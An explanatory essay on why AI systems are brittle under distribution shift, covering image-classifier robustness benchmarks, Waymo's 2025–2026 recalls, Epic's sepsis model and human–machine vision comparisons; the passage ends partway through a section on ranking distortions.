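# Why AI systems are brittle where people are robust

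## What does it mean for an AI system to be brittle?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle if its performance drops sharply under a change that leaves the task the same and that people can handle. A robust system keeps performing well when inputs or conditions change. This matters in deployment because the system will encounter accents or weather that its developers never collected examples of, and a good laboratory score is little guide to how it will perform then.

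Fog can make an image classifier mislabel objects that it labels correctly in clear photographs. An image classifier assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list, and much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a harder version of ImageNet's test photographs, made by using software to degrade them in 15 ways, including fog, each at five strengths. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) applied the same kinds of degradation to the inputs of ResNet-50, then a standard classifier. ResNet-50 labelled 76% of the clear photographs correctly but only 57% of the foggy ones, although the fog didn't change the objects in them or the correct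 labels.

### What a test score promises

Developers train an image classifier on examples, each an input paired with its right answer, instead of writing rules for recognising a dog. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers little by little to lower its average error on those examples. The developers keep other examples back as a test set and measure the model's accuracy on them to check whether it has learned anything that carries over to new pictures.

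*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) points out that developers almost always draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training set. Testing then can't reveal a flaw in the pool. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. Students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. A model could have used these differences to separate the two sets of samples almost perfectly, and a held-out test set would have confirmed the result.

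A distribution is the range of inputs a system meets and how often each kind occurs. Standard practice assumes that training examples, test examples and all later inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, accuracy on a random test sample is a fair estimate of accuracy in use, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. When the assumption fails, the estimate has no known relation to accuracy in use. For example, ResNet-50's 76% accuracy was correct for clear photographs but could not be assumed to hold for other images.

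A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and others out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Three kinds of distribution shift

If x is the input and y is the right answer, the distribution of pairs, p(x, y), can be factored as p(x) · p(y | x), how often each input occurs times how the answer depends on the input. It can also be factored as p(y) · p(x | y), how often each answer occurs times what the inputs look like given that answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of today's large general-purpose models, sorts shifts in this distribution by which factor changes.

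In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and is then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. Fog can cause the same kind of shift.

In label shift, the frequency of the classes changes, so p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of an outbreak, when flu becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people with flu cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 5% of patients have flu, a coughing patient has it with probability 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. When 30% have flu, that probability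 rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. A model trained when the rate was 5% might answer "no flu" for every coughing patient, because that was more likely to be right. At the 30% rate, the same answer is wrong for about four in five coughing patients.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, p(y | x). *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy haze on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but which might afterwards be COVID-19 pneumonia. A radiologist who hadn't heard of the pandemic would make the same mistake as a model trained before it, so this kind of failure is poor evidence of brittleness. In the textbook's extreme example, every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", with no change in the pictures. No learner could detect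 the switch from the pictures alone, so every method for coping with shift has to assume that something stays fixed.

Even when p(y | x) stays fixed, the data developers have limits what they can repair. The usual correction for covariate shift gives each training example a weight, p(x) in use divided by p(x) in training. If foggy pictures make up 1% of the training data and 50% of the pictures in use, each foggy example gets a weight of about 50. If the training data contain no foggy pictures, the weight for foggy pictures is infinite and the method fails.

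### Fog, new photographs, attacks and new tasks

Shifts also differ in where they come from, and a system can withstand one kind and fail under another. ImageNet-C consists of existing images that have been artificially degraded. A natural shift involves unmodified images from another source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used several natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in a variety of scenes.

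An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a system get it wrong, often through changes too small for a person to see. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over a set of common corruptions, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker can find for that particular model. A model with high average accuracy can still have very low worst-case accuracy. Natural corruptions such as snow don't adapt to defeat a model, as an attacker can. Lohn doubts that worst-case accuracy should count against a system in ordinary use, and compares it to a car, which nobody calls brittle even though any car enthusiast can drain its brake fluid.

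A task can be new to a system even when the input looks ordinary. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request to multiply twenty-digit numbers and a question about yesterday's news. A language model may handle every word of the news question and still lack the fact needed to answer it, and training on misspelt or noisy text would not supply that fact.

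Yin and colleagues showed that making a model more robust to one kind of image corruption can make it much less robust to another. They added random noise to the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy under shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, rose from 68% to 92%, but accuracy in fog fell from 90% to 72%. They explain that noise mostly disturbs fine detail, so the model comes to rely on broad patches of light and dark, which fog disturbs. This explanation is incomplete, because training on noise with the same mix of fine and coarse variation as fog reduced accuracy in the densest fog from 74% to 46%. Training on a varied mixture of image transformations improved results on nearly every corruption.

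Robustness to artificial corruptions is also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found a correlation of 0.24 between unusual robustness to corruptions and unusual robustness on ImageNetV2, a test set of new photographs. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to a few individual corruptions, such as blur, was a better predictor than average robustness across corruptions, but training on those corruptions did not bring the corresponding gain on new photographs.

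### How to measure brittleness

The obvious measure of brittleness is the drop in accuracy from ordinary data to shifted data. It requires only two numbers, but both are averages, which can hide a group of inputs on which the model does badly.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance on part of the data, so researchers also divide the data into groups and report the accuracy on the worst one. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. Their classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. If only the mix of these four groups changes, average accuracy cannot fall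 below the accuracy on the worst group. The weakness of this measure is that someone has to think of the groups beforehand.

Both measures leave out something that Taori and colleagues made central. Models that do better on ordinary data also tend to do better on shifted data, with no special robustness at all. Among 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers the relation was so regular that a fitted line predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost exactly. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that line:

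ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on ordinary data, acc₂ its accuracy on shifted data, and β the line fitted to baseline models. (They fitted it on a stretched scale that spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%; a plain straight line will do for illustration.)

Suppose model A is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 85% in fog, while model B is right 80% of the time in clear weather and 78% in fog. The foggy test set has 800 pictures in light fog, where A scores 93% and B scores 79%, and 200 in dense fog, where A scores 53% and B scores 74%. Suppose also that the baseline for accuracy in fog is β(x) = 1.2x − 29, where x is accuracy in clear weather and both are in percentage points. The baseline then predicts 85% in fog for A and 67% for B.

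| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in fog | 85% | 78% | A |
| Drop from clear weather | 10 points | 2 points | B |
| Worst-group accuracy in fog | 53% | 74% | B |
| Effective robustness | 0 points | +11 points | B |

A gets more foggy pictures right because it is more accurate on every kind of picture. Its ten-point loss is exactly what the line predicts for a model that accurate. B is mediocre on every kind of picture but loses far less than mediocre models usually do. The worst-group result depends on how A's 85% is split between light and dense fog. If A reached 85% by scoring about the same in both, it would beat B on the worst group too.

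The drop and effective robustness rank A and B the same way here, but they can disagree. A's effective robustness minus B's is 7 − 15s, where 7 is A's lead in fog, 15 is its lead in clear weather, and s is the slope of the line. Comparing drops assumes that s is 1, so that each extra point in clear weather should bring one extra point in fog. If ordinary models gained less than about 0.47 points in fog for each extra point in clear weather, A would have higher effective robustness than B despite its larger drop.

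Someone choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour would take A, unless mistakes in dense fog did the most harm, while a researcher looking for a training method to copy would study B. Taori and colleagues therefore say researchers should also check whether a method raises accuracy on shifted data compared with the same model without it. On one set of video frames, models hardened against adversarial attack averaged 6.7 points above the line but failed this check. Among the ResNet-50 versions, accuracy on the hardest frames was 8.5 points lower than without the hardening.

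How steeply performance must fall before a system counts as brittle is partly a matter of judgement. Lohn tested five classifiers on ten kinds of degradation at ten strengths and found mostly gradual decline, not the sudden failure that "brittle" suggests. But a gradual decline can still be much worse than a person's. Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, an earlier speech recogniser, whose word error rate rose from 5% on clean recordings of people reading aloud to 22% on recordings with real background noise. Human listeners' error rate rose from 6% to 12%. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) ranks distorted images by how far they lower people's accuracy, and finds that image models broadly follow the human decline, although people often did better under heavy blur.

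### Out-of-distribution for whom?

Researchers can check whether a foggy test picture is "out-of-distribution" for a classifier trained only on ImageNet by searching the training photographs for anything similar. They can't do this for a person because, as Xu and colleagues point out, people have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience. Most adults have seen plenty of fog, so when they recognise a dog in it, they may be coping with something new or remembering something familiar. Comparing them with a classifier that has never processed a foggy picture doesn't separate the ability to handle new conditions from past experience of those conditions.

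It is becoming harder to say what counts as out-of-distribution for large models, as it already is for people. Wang and colleagues describe training in several stages, typically first on a large body of text or images, then on examples of instructions with good responses, then on feedback about which answers people prefer. An input can be familiar from one stage and foreign to another. For example, a model may fail on a coding request in an odd format because it wasn't trained on that kind of instruction, even though it has the programming knowledge. Developers also often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders who claim that a test is out-of-distribution for a leading model are frequently making an informed guess.

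### From expert systems to learned systems

In the 1980s, much of applied AI consisted of expert systems, programs that applied rules written down from specialists' knowledge. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limits. Its example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on meningitis and infections of the blood and scored on a par with experts when used as intended. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead by the end of the treatment. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) blamed brittleness on a lack of general knowledge. People whose expertise runs out fall back on common sense and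 on analogies from other fields, so the CYC project set out to build a huge store of everyday facts that programs could use in the same way. Learning from examples later removed the need to write rules by hand, but the resulting systems were also called brittle, for a different reason. MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" to a bacterium missing from its lists, whereas an ordinary image classifier returns a label for any picture. Yin and colleagues suggest that perhaps the simplest explanation for the wrong labels is that training does not require models to be robust. It rewards any cue that predicts the answer in the training data, including shortcuts, which have little to do with the task.

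## How do deployed systems fail where people cope?

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it issued five recalls because the cars mishandled situations that drivers routinely deal with: stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand. By the company's own count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Both can be true because the behaviour behind the recalls seldom led to a crash.

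In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, that its vehicles have a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars and usually repairs them by updating their software, so a recall needn't take them off the road. The filings are useful here because they must describe the fault and include a chronology.

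### Stopped school buses

Texas drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove past while the buses' signals were still on. The Austin school district counted 19 violations, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

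In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus and moved the car forward to clear the way.

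School buses with flashing red lights are common, and Waymo's cars had responded to them before driving on. Nothing in the street had changed, but Waymo had changed the part of its software that makes predictions. Another part, which had caused no such trouble with the old predictions, behaved dangerously with the new ones. A distribution shift can therefore start inside a system, when developers change a component that feeds another.

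Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

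One later incident doesn't fit a simple contrast between machines and people, because the software did better than the drivers around it until it acted on a person's advice. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the incident from video. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before the assistant answered no. The Waymo then drove on, and a fifth car followed it past the bus.

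### Water, cones and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. More training images of floods would not obviously have helped, because the car had detected the water but responded wrongly. When Waymo filed the recall of 3,791 cars, it had no final repair. It had restricted where and when the cars could drive, to make them less likely to encounter a flood on a fast road.

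Detection failed in Phoenix in April, when six Waymos drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put new precautions in place. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software in the Bay Area cases may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given avoiding other freeway hazards a higher priority than staying out, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in another May incident, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights.

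Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and had updated the software on all of them by 29 June. The update was supposed to help the cars recognize construction zones, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow down whenever they might be in one. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco.

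California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections in response to the incidents in May.

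Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One of them, recall 26E086000, concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Both recalls appear to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo's remedy for closed lanes so far is to keep the cars off freeways altogether.

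The highway patrol incident comes closest in this record to testing how people and software handle something new. In what Californians call a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can overtake, usually to clear the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one soon after moving to California. He slowed down and stayed behind because he reasoned that the officers probably didn't want anyone to pass. The Waymo tried to get past. One motorist's memory is thin evidence about drivers in general, but by his account he worked out what the officers wanted without knowing what a traffic break was.

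Engineers call such situations the long tail, meaning the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. A company can fix its software to handle them one at a time, as Waymo tried to do with construction zones, or keep its cars away from them, as it did with floods and then with freeways. Keeping the cars away protects the public but doesn't make the software any less brittle.

### An officer goes out of view

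The other November recall, 26E087000, followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts the crash from Waymo's filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

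A federal crash report that Waymo submitted that month probably describes the same event, since the month, the officers and the order of events match. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic and set off once the cross traffic had cleared. A car then entered from the side because an officer had directed it to. The Waymo, moving at 8 mph, slowed to yield, but the front corners of the two cars collided. Nobody reported an injury, but at least one of the cars was towed.

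When an officer tells a driver to wait, the driver waits until the officer lifts the instruction, even if a lorry hides the officer for a few seconds. AutoSpies concludes that the car in effect forgot the instruction. That is a natural reading, but the software may instead have been waiting for the cross traffic and never have registered the officer's gesture. The crash report mentions no signal to the Waymo, only that the car stopped and then left when the cross traffic had gone. According to Reuters, Waymo said that the car followed the officer's directions and that something then obstructed the officer, which favours the first reading. Fixing the first fault would mean keeping an instruction in force after its source disappears, while fixing the second would mean recognising the gesture. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6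 November.

### Fewer crashes per mile

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It counts 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

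The company builds its human benchmark from police crash records and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also accounts for those that go unreported. The benchmark leaves out freeways, where the cars drove into construction zones.

Other comparisons point the same way. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who are Waymo's own researchers, compared eleven types of crashes over 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found in 2026 that driverless Waymos were involved in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites that result but compares the types of crashes that occur rather than how often they occur.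 Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

Jang also found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger to injure, which accounts for part of their advantage in injuries. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, which removes about two fifths of the gap. This adjustment changes the share of crashes that injure someone but not the crash rate. Empty cars also can't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians.

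### How a safer driver can be worse in one situation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that robotaxis crash a fifth as often as human drivers in ordinary driving, but are a hundred times as likely to crash at a junction where an officer is directing traffic. Both meet such a junction once every 10,000 miles. The total number of crashes per million miles for each is then a + f × q, where a is the number of ordinary crashes per million miles, f is the number of such junctions per million miles, and q is the chance of a crash at each junction.

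| Per million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crashes (a) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Junctions with an officer (f) | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of a crash at each (q) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Crashes at those junctions (f × q) | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| All crashes | 4.001 | 0.9 |

The robotaxis have 78% fewer crashes overall. If engineers made them as good as people at these junctions, the figure would rise only to 80%, so the fault and its repair barely affect the average. Average accuracy hid the classifier's trouble with waterbirds on land in the same way.

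The result depends on f, how often the situation arises. If officers directed traffic at one junction about every 310 miles, the two totals would be equal. If they did so more often, the robotaxis would be more dangerous than human drivers, even though their skills had not changed. Expanding onto new kinds of road changes f for many situations at once. Waymo added freeways in several cities in late 2025, and the construction-zone incidents followed within months.

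The average also shows little about who bears the risk. Everyone on the road benefits from fewer ordinary crashes, but a car that ignores cones endangers the people working behind them. California's regulator cited the presence of those workers as its reason for the ban, and a low crash rate on city streets doesn't address that concern.

These failures also happen in clusters. Waymos entered closed freeway areas five times on 19 April, seven times on 18 May and three times on 5 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, one after another, until somebody intervenes. The San Francisco power cut also stalled many robotaxis. Shared software helps when a repair works, because every car then improves within days.

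### What recalls and crash counts leave out

The number of vehicles in a recall doesn't show how often they failed. In its filing on school buses, Waymo estimated that 100% of 3,067 cars had the defect, meaning that all of them ran the faulty software, though they wouldn't necessarily pass every bus. The recall over closed lanes covers 4,488 cars and lists 11 incidents.

Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how often the cars encountered stopped school buses. The 19 violations in Austin that autumn would be a failure rate of about 1% if Waymos there encountered 2,000 stopped school buses, but about 0.01% if they encountered 200,000. The recall filing doesn't include this number. The count of violations is also uncertain. NPR quotes NHTSA's judgement that similar earlier incidents were likely, given how far the cars had driven. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph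 vehicles passing its stop arm. If a bus has no such cameras, there may be no record of a violation outside the company's own data.

Waymo stressed that no collision had resulted from its cars passing buses, but schools in Austin and Atlanta had recorded only 25 violations in total, too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each violation carried the same independent risk of a collision, 25 without one would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 11% per violation.

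People's failures in the same situations are even harder to find. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing omits the figures. Without them, outsiders can't check Peña's claim that the repaired cars did better than people. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, but a human driver's mistake doesn't lead to a recall.

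Even crash records that cover both driverless cars and human drivers can mislead, because operators often tow a driverless car with light damage if it can't resume driving by itself. When Jang counted every crash that led to a tow as serious, reversing crashes looked ten times as prominent among driverless cars as among human drivers. No serious reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

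### A sepsis model at another hospital

Researchers can measure how often a medical model fails by running it on every patient in a hospital's records and counting the cases it misses. The best-known example is an older model sold to hospitals by Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software. It warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

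Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the value was 0.63. At the alarm setting they examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alarms in 18% of all hospital stays. About one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

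The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap, since Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Models can lose accuracy between sites for other reasons too. Some X-ray models, for example, learned to tell which hospital an image came from. Epic revised the sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This advice treats each hospital as a separate distribution and gives up on one model that works everywhere. Researchers have raised similar concerns in laboratory science, including in a 2026 *PLOS Biology* paper titled *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*.

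The Michigan study also partly records how people did on the cases the system got wrong, which the recall filings do not. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 1,030 still received antibiotics in time. But the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly.

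## How do people and machines compare in controlled tests?

Laboratory tests can show how people handle the inputs on which machines fail, because researchers give both the same pictures. Crash records and recalls rarely show this. In most of these tests, people and models name the object in a photograph that software has blurred, rotated or covered in noise. In 2018, people were more accurate than the standard networks on most distortions. By 2021, the best models were at least as accurate as people on most of them. In 2025, the best models did well even on distortions designed to be new to them, although people and models still get different pictures wrong.

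### People were ahead in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet at recognizing photographs degraded in twelve ways. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the person then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or airplane. People gave 82,880 answers in total, though most of the twelve experiments had only five or six participants. The networks normally assign probabilities to 1,000 labels, so the researchers added up the probabilities of all the labels in each category, such as all the dog breeds.

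The networks matched people on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better under blur, rotation and random noise. In strong noise, one of the networks classified almost every image as "bottle", while people kept using all 16 categories about equally.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new copies of ResNet-50, each on one kind of distortion, and each copy beat people by a large margin on that distortion. But a network trained on uniform noise, which changes every pixel's brightness by a random amount, did little better than guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, although the researchers checked human performance on salt-and-pepper noise only informally. Even networks trained on eight distortions scored only 11% to 14% on the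 kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

### Models caught up on accuracy

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, again with 200 milliseconds of viewing. Models trained on far larger image collections now matched or beat people on most of the sets. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and averaged 83% over the 17 sets, well above people, while ResNet-50 averaged 56%.

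Large collections of web images contain plenty of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so these models may have been trained on the kinds of distortion used to test them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions designed to be very rare on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another scatters hundreds of small image patches ("stickers") over it. Nineteen students each saw two of the six distortions and had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

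| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Light and dark checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions. People averaged 47.0%, and even combining the best person's score on each distortion gives only 55.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, while one version of the older ResNet-50 scored 20%.

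Two of the models' three big wins came on distortions that hide most of the object. The stickers cover between 66% and 92% of it, depending on the strength of the distortion. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use whatever background remains visible, which would be a shortcut, like relying on water to recognise a waterbird. The table therefore shows that the models name these pictures more accurately than people do, but not that they recognise the hidden objects better.

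Newer models have also improved at describing whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that models made fewer mistakes in recognising objects over the decade on the harder of its two sets of pictures. Even the older models recognised objects well on the easier set.

### Do they get the same pictures wrong?

A person and a model that each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly might fail on the same 20 pictures or on completely different ones. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure called error consistency. It starts with how often two observers are both right or both wrong, then subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

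If the two observers' errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% by chance. In general, for observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the two observers who are each right on 80 of 100 pictures, this gives:

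| Errors in common, out of 20 each | Agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 (chance) | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

An agreement of 84% sounds high, but it is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

The clearest result in *Beyond accuracy* came from 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. If each observer got 20 of 100 pictures wrong, two people would share about nine errors and a person and the network about five, compared with four by chance. The networks agreed with one another far more than people did, with ResNet-50 scoring 0.711 with CORnet-S. Although CORnet-S was modelled on the primate visual system, it was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was.

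The 2021 comparison found that greater accuracy didn't reliably make models' errors more like people's. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, had the highest error consistency with people, at 0.281. ResNet-50 scored 0.208, and Noisy Student scored 0.169 despite having the best accuracy. The more accurate models made more human-like errors on the five image sets where people were still ahead, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, but not on the other twelve.

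Some of this pattern follows from how error consistency is calculated. Two observers can reach a score of 1 only if they are equally accurate. On the checkerboard pictures in LAION-C, the best overall model was right 97% of the time and the average person 53%. The highest possible score for that pair is about 0.06, because the model makes too few errors to match the person's. A low score for a model that far outperforms people is therefore weak evidence that it recognizes images differently. As a model's accuracy catches up with people's, its highest possible score rises, which may explain part of the improvement on the five sets.

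Small samples are another problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 answers from each observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. The paper also rechecks an influential set of comparisons between networks and brains, and finds many of the results statistically unreliable. The test with conflicting shapes and textures was large enough by this standard, but the 2020 tests on silhouettes and line drawings used only 160 pictures each.

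Li and colleagues also measured error consistency on their new distortions and found no value above about 0.45 between models and people. They conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But only one person saw each picture, so they couldn't measure error consistency between people. If that were also around 0.45, the most human-like models would already be as consistent with people as people are with each other.

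### Ranking distortions by how hard people find them

Xu and colleagues went back to the human answers from 2021, which do include several people's responses to the same pictures. They suspected that averaging over easy and hard distortions had hidden differences between models. The settings in the software don't solve this, since the third level of blur may be much harder for people than the third level of noise. They therefore scored each distortion, at each strength, by how far it lowered human accuracy:

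score = (average for distorted pictures − average for clear pictures) / spread for clear pictures

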